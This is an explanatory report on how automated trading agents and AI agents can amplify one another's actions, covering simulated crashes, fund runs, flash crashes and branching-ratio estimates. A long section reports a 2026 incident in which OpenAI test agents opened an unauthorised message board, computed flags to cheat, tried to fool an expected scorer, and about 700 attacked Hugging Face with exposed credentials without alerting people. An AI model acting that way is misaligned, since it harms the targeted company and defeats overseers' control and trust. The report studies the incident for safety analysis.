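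The market is also small. Selling about $12 million over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6 percent, and Wang and Saxena compare the market to that of a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, a crash required 1,500 agents. They point out that 1,500 is about 1 percent of the more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to own the same share and follow the same model's decisions, which seems unlikely for a thinly traded share.

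Crashes were also less likely when agents decided at different intervals, though a larger number of agents could offset this. In the main experiment, every agent decided every 240 seconds, so all those who were going to sell did so within four minutes, and the fake report crashed a market with 400 agents in every run. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the report crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 percent with 600.

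During the main experiment, the agents act on fixed probabilities taken from language models' earlier answers, without consulting the models again. There were only nine answers for each combination of price change, news and holding, so the researchers redrew them at random to test how much the results varied. For 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger fall stayed between about 16 and 18 percent in most cases. For 800 Gemini agents, the chance that the gradual sale became a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the Gemini results on falling prices are weak evidence.

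In a smaller test, Luna made a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the fake report. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with fixed probabilities. This strengthens the main result, at least for Luna.

Real agents might also have safeguards that the simulated ones lack. The researchers reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that could stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had published their code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, but none could send an order to a broker either. Anyone who wants to trade with one has to add that connection, and US rules require brokers to block orders above preset limits. Knight Capital showed that such limits can fail badly, but the simulation without safeguards is closer to a worst case than to a typical broker's system.

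Finally, these agents do not plan. They can't exchange messages, and they see other agents' activity only through the price. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent that expected others to sell would try to sell first or wait to buy from them at a lower price.

### Trial-and-error learners and a run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies agents whose best choice depends directly on what the others do. The agents have invested in a mutual fund and must decide whether to withdraw their money early. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the paper in May 2026, but it does not represent the bank's views.

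In a hypothetical fund, ten investors have each put in $100, and the assets will grow by 20 percent if the fund can hold them to the end. To pay an investor who leaves early, the fund has to sell assets at 80 cents on the dollar, so each $100 withdrawal uses up $125 of assets.

| Investors who leave early | What each remaining investor gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | $120.00 |
| 2 | $112.50 |
| 4 | $100.00 |
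| 6 | $75.00 |
| 8 | $0 |

Each of the ten should leave if they expect more than four others to leave, and stay if they expect fewer. Either a run or everyone staying can therefore sustain itself. If everyone expects a run, leaving is sensible, even though all ten would have done better if they had all stayed. If the investments are very good or very bad, the best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

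The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor in a game like this. One used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each possible action, usually takes the one with the highest score, occasionally tries another, and updates that action's score after seeing the result. The other was a language model that reasoned about the situation.

Both the Q-learning investors and the language models made the expected choice when the investments were clearly good or clearly bad. In between, the Q-learning investors settled on a threshold of investment quality, below which they all left and above which they all stayed. The language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, even with identical instructions, so some left and some stayed.

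Next, the researchers added a risk that the investment would fail completely, while keeping its average return the same. This should not affect investors who care only about the average return, and it barely affected the language models. But the Q-learning investors began to leave far too often, including when staying was the better choice.

The reason is the hot stove effect. Suppose leaving always pays $100, while staying pays $125 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $112.50. A program's score for staying is $120, and after each result it moves the score 30 percent of the way towards the amount it received. One failure cuts the score to $84, so the program starts leaving. It now rarely stays, so it has little chance to get the two good results in a row from staying that would raise the score back above $100.

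A score that is too high gets corrected because the program keeps acting on it, but a score that is too low can last for a long time. In the fund, a low score also affects the other programs, because as more programs leave, the fund sells more assets at a loss and staying actually becomes a worse choice.

This looks like a run, but the Q-learning investors influence one another earlier than traders do in a falling-market cascade, over many rounds of training. By the end, each has learned a rule that it would follow even if it saw no one else leave, so stopping communication on the day of the run would be too late.

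The language models agreed much more closely in another version, where no investor knew exactly how good the investments were and each received a slightly different private estimate. These estimates gave the models a basis for similar guesses about the other investors. Coordination therefore depended on the information investors received as well as on the type of AI.

The strength of the clue agents share helps explain why language models acted almost unanimously in the experiment by Wang and Saxena and so differently in the one by Anand and colleagues. A report of accounting irregularities gives every agent the same strong reason to sell, while the middle range of the fund game offers no such clue. Wang and Saxena also cite research in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, so many agents do not necessarily provide much variety.

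### Speculators that learn to hold back

Agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated Q-learning speculators who had private information about an asset's value. The speculators learned, without communicating or being told to cooperate, to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and so earned higher profits.

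Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $110. Each share either of them buys raises the price for both by one cent.

| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 333 | $1,112 | $1,112 |
| 250 | 250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 375 | 250 | $1,406 | $938 |

A and B each make more if both buy 250 shares than if they compete and buy 333 each. But if B buys only 250, A can make even more by buying 375, so such restraint usually breaks down between competitors who can't make an agreement.

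Dou and colleagues found two ways in which collusion between trading programs could survive. In some conditions, the programs learned to react when the price suggested that someone had traded too heavily. They then all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In other conditions, the programs learned badly. When an aggressive trade happened to lose money, they avoided trying it again, and because they shared this bias, they all held back. Anand and colleagues think this second result resembles the excessive withdrawals in their own experiment.

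This kind of coordination is gradual and does not itself cause a crash, but it shows that blocking messages between agents is not enough to keep them acting independently. That also matters for deliberate defection. However, the speculators learned to coordinate by repeating the same game a very large number of times, and agents facing a new situation would not have that practice.

### The Bank of England's warnings

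The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Jonathan Hall, one of its members, warned in 2024 that "deep trading agents" might collude or make volatility worse, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point but was watching for herding, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

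By April 2026 the Bank of England was running Project Logos, which puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told parliament in a letter that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

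Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* on 30 June that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drifted from what their owners intended. She also raised, as a question for research, the possibility of an emergency mechanism that would restrict or halt trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI caused a collapse.

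A market-wide stop would keep selling or uncertainty from spreading from halted markets to open ones, as happened in 2015 and 2016, but someone would still have to decide what triggers it. A slower sell-off might not set off a price-based trigger in time, as happened with Limit Up-Limit Down in the simulation. If the trigger is a faulty model, the authorities need to know which orders come from it, and trading records normally identify accounts, not the software behind them.

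The Bank of England's *Speeches* lists another speech by Hall, *Principals and Agents*, on 11 November. The next day, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. That month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

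### How much autonomous trading exists

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of UK financial firms in October 2026. Business Quarter gives these results for the firms that answered in full:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
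| With broad autonomy | 2% |

Only 105 firms gave full answers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2 percent is about two firms. The results describe only the firms that took part, and they cover all kinds of financial work, so an agent that handles customer complaints counts as much as one that trades. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

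Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster than trading firms are. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts suggest real demand, but that count doesn't show how much money the agents control, how often they trade without asking their owners, or how many use the same model.

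## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

The agents in the simulated markets could influence one another only through prices and payoffs. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. Outside markets, this is probably the closest real case of many AI agents joining an unauthorised action.

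Most of the evidence comes from two reports of 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes the security failure, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from METR's report.

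Three people could not read that much text, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. METR warned that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was a separate run of an AI model in its own isolated computer environment. It had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its instructions prohibited any other route.

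The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into this way, which they had not intended. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal OpenAI system, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents took only four hours to develop a way to work out the flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not set one up.

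The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that passed could not tell the others. The trial-and-error investors in the fund experiment had a similar problem, since they avoided the choice that would have shown them they were wrong.

Agents at OpenAI had used message boards before. According to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on 12 May asking others to upload it, and from the next day other agents found such notes and added their own. After a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, staff traced the activity to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using a shared system as a message board. Staff decided that the test did not have to stop.

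A week later the agents' traffic crashed that system. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed signals. As with the emails at Knight Capital, nobody who could have acted on the information recognised its importance.

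### How participation grew

The attack began as a side project. On 9 July the agent that had started the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c took up the search, found working credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them.

Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private. A second agent repeated this and posted the method. A third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The times for 8 to 12 July in this table are in UTC, and METR reconstructed many of them:

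| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c finds and posts Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c first obtains private data from a server |
| 11 July, about 08:00 to 09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents gain deeper access, and most messages now concern the attack |
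| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the company knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

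Before the first success on 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were doing something connected with Hugging Face. That share then rose above 90 percent. METR bases the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. At least 480 of them took part, so around 200 of the 700 attackers must have been more recent arrivals. Agents that found the board during the attack usually joined it very quickly.

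Many of the other 500 of the 1,200 agents had probably finished their runs before the attack started, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. The 90 percent figure is also weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. They were also unrepresentative, because many had gone looking for a way to cheat and all were already using an unauthorised channel.

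### What the agents wanted

METR had its analysis agents look for the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
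| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer. METR concluded that this drove the attack more than stealing answers did. That makes sense, because the agents could already work out the flags and believed they needed a way to make their cheating look legitimate. However, METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the first two reasons overlap. An agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

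Many agents had only a vague idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them, but they hoped to find something useful and share it. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and some gave up their chance of passing to run an experiment for the others. METR didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

In the threshold model, an agent joins sooner if it counts the benefits to hundreds of others as well as to itself. Some agents still needed persuading. When one hesitated over an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, another urged it to honour its commitment because the result would save hundreds.

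### Cascade or common response?

Most of the 700 agents relied on credentials and methods that others had posted, so they probably would not have attacked Hugging Face that day if they had been unable to see one another's messages. In that sense the attack was a cascade. The steps from one agent's request to the alert on 11 July are unusually well documented.

But many of these agents might have used the same method just as readily without others' example, if they had found it themselves. Agent 38148c used it before hundreds of others had joined.

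The agents also had a lot in common. About 95 percent were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had tasks from the same test. Copies of a model often have the same idea independently. Here, agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it. In May, an agent in an unrelated training run had guessed, apparently without encouragement from others, that a file it needed came from Hugging Face, and had used someone's exposed login token to look for it.

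Training may have made the agents more alike in this respect. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, but METR's agreement did not let it investigate whether this training explained their behaviour. If it did, some of the agents' influence on one another came before the attack, as it did for the investors that learned to run on a fund.

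The speed at which agents joined could help show whether they were responding to a single post or to one another. Suppose a hypothetical board has 500 agents, 100 of which are already taking part. If all of them are responding to one post, half of the remaining agents might read it and join each hour. If they are instead responding to how many others have joined, the share of remaining agents that joins each hour might match the share already taking part. That share would start at 20 percent and rise as more agents joined.

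| Hours after the post | Taking part, if agents respond to the post | Taking part, if agents respond to one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 180 |
| 2 | 400 | 295 |
| 3 | 450 | 416 |
| 4 | 475 | 486 |

In both versions, more than 90 percent end up taking part, but joining peaks in the first hour in the first version and in the third hour in the second. On 11 July, the busiest hour for joining began more than three hours after 38148c's success, which looks more like the second version.

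This is weak evidence. New discoveries kept making the attack more attractive, OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and agents busy with other work may have read the alert late. Any of these could have delayed the peak even if no agent was influenced by how many others had joined.

The written reasoning gives some direct evidence of imitation. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the impossible task, which many other agents shared, and its peers' actions. We can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough, or how many agents reasoned the same way. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced a decision.

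Researchers could help to settle this by giving copies of the model the same impossible task and the same method of attack, and telling only some of them that hundreds of others were already using it. METR could not run this test on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. Until someone runs such an experiment, the most plausible reading is that the opportunity spread as a cascade among agents that were mostly willing already. The reports do not establish how much of that willingness came from seeing others take part.

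### Agents that declined or objected

METR found one agent that recognised another agent's actions as malicious and refused outright to join in. Up to about 50 of the 533 longer-standing agents did not join, though not necessarily because they objected. Some agents kept working on their own tasks.

Other agents continued the attack but limited what they would do. One realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. 38148c, the agent whose discoveries had made the attack possible, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had asked accepted the veto.

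So a single objection on the board could stop an action, at least when the agent proposing it was willing to wait. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky proposal. METR does not describe any veto of the attack as a whole.

No agent alerted a person either. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and they did not look for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board with the agents causing the problem.

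### Neither a flash crash nor a planned revolt

The attack on Hugging Face had no equivalent of the buyers who reverse a flash crash. Each success gave other agents more reason to join, and restoring access controls afterwards could not undo the copying of private data. The agents' interest faded somewhat when they learned little about the scorer, but activity fell mainly because so many of them stopped running at once. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, but doesn't know what. The attack also spread over hours instead of seconds, and the agents divided up the work, which the trading programs of 2010 could not do.

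The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to pass the test, the goal OpenAI had given them, and wasn't a planned revolt. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive humans. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code.

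However, the agents knew they were breaking their instructions. In transcripts that METR read, they often wrote that their actions were unintended or outside their task. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion a few weeks earlier, in July, that they may not have thought of it as cheating. OpenAI also called the actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. The agents' behavior meets part of the definition of deliberate defection because they knowingly broke their instructions, but they did so in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI had given them rather than aims of their own, which the definition also requires.

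The agents' wish to help one another is harder to classify, because the test did not require it and some agents put it ahead of their own score. They could have learned it in training as a useful way to finish tasks, or helping could have become closer to an aim in itself. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether these agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

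## How the speed of a cascade compares with human response

OpenAI's agents spent most of a day attacking Hugging Face, while sterling reached its low in 38 seconds during the 2016 flash crash. A day is long enough for people to step in, but OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own. Whether people can stop a cascade depends on both its speed and the slowest part of their response.

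### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

To stop something going wrong, people have to notice it, understand it well enough to know what would help, decide to do it, and act. Reaction times are usually measured for a familiar signal with a known response. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that her king is in checkmate, and puts the time to notice a cue and physically react at about a second in many activities. A trader who is ready to press the right button might react that quickly, but working out which button to press can take much longer.

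At Knight Capital, the warning emails began 89 minutes before the market opened, so staff had time to notice the fault before it did serious harm. When they noticed it, they misunderstood it and had no rule for when to disconnect, and their response made it worse. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' message board two weeks before the attack but decided the test could continue.

In this table, the worst point is the most extreme price, except for Knight, where it is the end of the faulty trading, and Hugging Face, where it is when the agents gained deeper access.

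| Event | Time to the worst point | What stopped it | Time until people understood the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 6 May 2010 | 13 minutes | An automatic pause, returning buyers, or both | Almost five months, and still disputed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Knight's staff | Unclear; official account in 2013 |
| False AP tweet, 2013 | About 2 minutes | Returning buyers | Minutes |
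| Treasury market, 2014 | 6 minutes | Returning sellers | Never established |
| SPY fund, 24 August 2015 | About 5 minutes | Returning buyers | Months, and only partly |
| Sterling, 2016 | 38 seconds | Returning buyers | Months, and only partly |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | About 11 hours | An unexplained shutdown of many agents, then Hugging Face's staff | 9 days to learn whose agents they were, over 6 weeks for a full account |

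The crypto crash of October 2025 has no row because prices differed so much between exchanges that it had no single worst point.

Knight is the only case in which people clearly ended the whole event, and they needed 45 minutes. In most of the others, buyers or sellers came back before anyone could have known what had happened. Some of these traders were probably people, but they only had to decide that the price looked wrong. People could explain the AP case quickly because its cause was one false statement, which AP itself could deny.

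In the 2010 crash, computers reacted much faster than people could explain what had happened. The CME's computers reacted within the same second as the last plunge. Over the next four days, its staff reviewed an hour of trading that involved more than 9,000 user IDs, and they could describe the final half-second almost order by order. Yet Duffy told Congress they had found no trading in the CME's markets that contributed to the fall in share prices. The CFTC and SEC staff report, which gave one large seller a central role in the crash, came out on 30 September.

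According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the researchers published their first results, so they could not directly estimate how much high-frequency trading cost slower market makers.

### Price changes shorter than a human reaction

The events in the table lasted long enough for people to at least see them. Johnson and colleagues looked for events too brief for people to see. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or a dozen or more per trading day across the whole market. These included both falls and rises, and most of the published examples reversed almost at once. The University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), gives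 the title of their 2013 paper as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

Shorter events were more common, with moves lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds about ten times as frequent as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a distribution often found in market prices, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The power law no longer fitted when the researchers included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a switch from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

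They attribute this to fast programs crowding into the same strategies. In their model, each agent looks at the last *m* price changes and follows whichever of its strategies has recently worked best. Agents draw from 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies, or 16 if *m* is 3. Few of eight agents would share a strategy, but 1,600 agents would average 100 per strategy, and those sharing one would buy or sell together without any coordination. Programs built for speed have to be simple, so *m* is small and crowding is likely.

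When agents act more or less independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes the typical price swing only about 10 times larger. If they are crowded, the same increase in their number makes the swing 100 times larger. This is mainly a common response, because the agents follow the same rule on the same signal, but each round of trading also produces the next signal.

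The data don't show that this happened, because they don't identify the traders. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that choosing between them might require knowing who the traders were. A short event also doesn't have to involve a fast decision. A person can spend all morning deciding on a large sale that an exchange then carries out in 400 milliseconds.

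*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examines how 5,140 mini flash crashes unfolded during four especially volatile months and attributes them to market rules. US rules protect the best price on each exchange, but not offers at worse prices. A trader can therefore use an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best offers on every exchange and sends the rest of the order to a single exchange.

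Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $10.00, $9.90 and $9.70, while exchange B has buyers for 100 at $10.00 and for 1,000 at $9.99. Someone wants to sell 400 shares immediately. They send 100 to B, which uses up the demand there at $10.00, and 300 to A. The price on A drops 3 percent, to $9.70, although B still has buyers for 1,000 shares at $9.99. Nobody has reacted to anybody, so this is neither a cascade nor a common response.

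Golub and colleagues found that sweep orders started 68 percent of the events. Another 5 percent began when an exchange automatically passed on part of an order and filled the rest itself, and the remaining 28 percent fitted neither description. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a rule aimed at falling prices could not be the whole explanation, because rises were as common as falls. That argument doesn't count against Golub's account, because the rule on best prices applies equally to buying and selling.

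Golub and colleagues still thought that high-frequency traders were probably responsible, because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders. They called this speculation, and a sweep order's label shows how a trade was carried out but not why. There was also some sign that other traders reacted, because in 38 percent of the events the best displayed offers disappeared before the public data feed could report that they had gone.

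High-frequency traders don't usually seem to join in either. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that on average they supplied liquidity during extreme moves, by taking the other side of slower traders' orders, and found little evidence that they caused such moves. But this held only when a single share was moving; when several moved at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. For the shortest crashes, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, called the traders' behaviour "ambiguous".

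The most recent evidence, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), attributes these events mainly to liquidity. The paper compares several years of US share trading and finds similar patterns in each. That fits the view that most of these events occur when large orders meet few offers, and that the "cyber mob" Johnson described in the press release is at best a partial explanation.

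Flash crashes happen too fast for people to intervene. On 23 March 2012 the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares at $15.25, and within 1.5 seconds a series of sweep orders had taken the price to a fiftieth of a cent. People could only withdraw the shares from trading afterwards. Even the smaller crashes had effects that lasted long enough for people to react. In Golub and colleagues' sample, the average gap between the best offers to buy and sell across all exchanges rose from 0.24 to 0.58 percent over the following minute.

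### How long a chain becomes

Sweep orders can produce a sudden fall without any chain of reactions. Where there is a chain, its length depends on the branching ratio, *n*. To estimate it, researchers often use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists used it to describe how earthquakes set off aftershocks. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, write it as

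*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *h*(*t* − *tᵢ*).

Here *λ*(*t*) is the expected number of events per second at time *t*. The background rate *μ* covers events with outside causes, such as news. The function *h* gives the amount that each earlier event, at time *tᵢ*, still adds to the rate. The integral of *h* over all the time after an event is *n*, the number of further events that event is expected to trigger.

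One event triggers *n* others on average, those trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the whole chain has an expected size of

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

At *n* = 0.9, the average chain has ten events, nine of which are reactions, so *n* is also the share of all events that other events triggered. A small increase in *n* lengthens the average chain much more when *n* is close to 1. Raising *n* from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 2 percent to the chain, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it.

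This formula does not include the time between events, so a chain with *n* = 0.9 has ten events on average whether it takes a second or a year.

### What speed changes

Above *n* = 1, each generation of events tends to be larger than the last. A chain started by one event may still die out by chance, as about 69 percent do in a Hawkes process with *n* = 1.2, but once a chain has grown to a fair size it is unlikely to stop by itself. At *n* = 1.2, the generations grow a thousandfold in about 38 steps. This takes 38 seconds if traders react to one another in a second, and 38 days if they take a day, which is long enough to hold an inquiry and change the rules.

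Now suppose that 100 events have just happened and that people need ten minutes to respond. By then, the expected size of the latest generation is:

| Length of a step | Steps in ten minutes | Latest generation, *n* = 1.2 | Latest generation, *n* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 620 | 11 |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 5.6 million | 0 |

In the last row, people arrive too late in both cases. With *n* at 0.8, the chain has already died out, as a typical flash crash has by the time anyone investigates. With *n* at 1.2, the chain would in practice have run out of agents, money or offers to trade against long before reaching 5.6 million. Speed removed the period in which people could have changed the outcome, though it did not make either chain grow or shrink.

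In real cascades, speed and strength are less separate. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that decided more often caused deeper falls. Faster reactions can therefore raise *n* as well as shorten the steps.

### Did automation raise the branching ratio?

Filimonov and Sornette estimated *n* for the E-mini from 1998 to 2010. They counted each change in the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell as an event, which gave them about 24 million events. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and found that *n* was about 0.3 until 2000, reached 0.6 by late 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 on. At those values, the average chain would have grown from about 1.4 events to about 4. They attributed the rise in *n* to algorithmic and high-frequency trading, which spread over the same years.

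They also compared two days in 2010 with similar price falls and trading volumes. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, *n* stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. The estimate was already unusually high at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before Waddell & Reed's program started selling.

This was a weak early warning, because "unusually high" meant above a level that one reading in twenty exceeds. With a new reading every five minutes, an alarm set at this level would go off about four times on an average day. The data for the crash are also rough. Times were recorded only to the second, and at the peak the midpoint changed 194 times in one second, so the researchers had to spread those changes at random within that second.

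The long-term rise is the more contested claim. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found that *n* had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. The disagreement is about how long one price change keeps influencing others. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence fades quickly, at a constant rate, whereas Hardiman and colleagues, who fitted their model to two months of trading at a time, found that it fades slowly, with a small part lasting for weeks.

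Suppose that every event triggers exactly one more on average, so the true *n* is 1. In 1998, perhaps 30 percent of these reactions come within half an hour. In a study that uses half-hour windows, the later reactions look like new events with outside causes, so the estimate of *n* is 0.3. By 2010 trading is faster and 75 percent of reactions come within half an hour, so the same method gives 0.75, even though each event still triggers only one more on average.

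Hardiman and colleagues tested this by generating artificial data in which *n* was always 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions changed. When they analysed the data with Filimonov and Sornette's method, *n* appeared to start below 1 and rise steadily, much as in the original study. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that short windows make *n* look too low. A review, *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), reports that Hardiman and Bouchaud later reached the same result by a method that doesn't assume a particular pattern of fading.

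On this evidence, Hardiman's side has the stronger case about the long-term trend, but the true level of *n* remains unsettled. A Hawkes process treats clustered events as triggering one another unless the background rate accounts for them. In the lecture hall with the fire alarm, people leave within a minute of each other, which could easily be counted as imitation. The same could happen with investors who are all digesting the same bad news over an afternoon. A large order that a program splits into hundreds of small ones also looks like a chain, as Filimonov and Sornette recognised, and one program was doing this on 6 May 2010. An estimate of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of price changes were traders reacting to one another.

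Both sides agree that reactions within half an hour became more common. Hardiman and colleagues found that the shortest reaction time fell exponentially, at roughly the rate computers became faster. In their view, runaway bursts of trading were as inevitable in 1998 as in 2011, but by 2011 they could happen much faster. Faster reactions are therefore the best-supported effect of automation and the one that matters most for human response, whether or not automation also made chains longer.

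### Which interventions can wait for the event

People cannot intervene in an event that lasts less than a second, so any protection has to be automatic. The CME's trading pause on 6 May 2010 was automatic. People had decided in advance when trading should stop and for how long, so no one had to understand the crash before the pause could begin. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more pauses of this kind, which exchanges' computers could start when they detected a large imbalance between buying and selling.

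A pause does not by itself lower the branching ratio, so if nothing changes during it, the chain resumes where it stopped. Limits on how much each agent may lose or sell at once can directly reduce the number of reactions. These limits also have to be in place before the event, because there is no time to change hundreds of programs while prices are falling.

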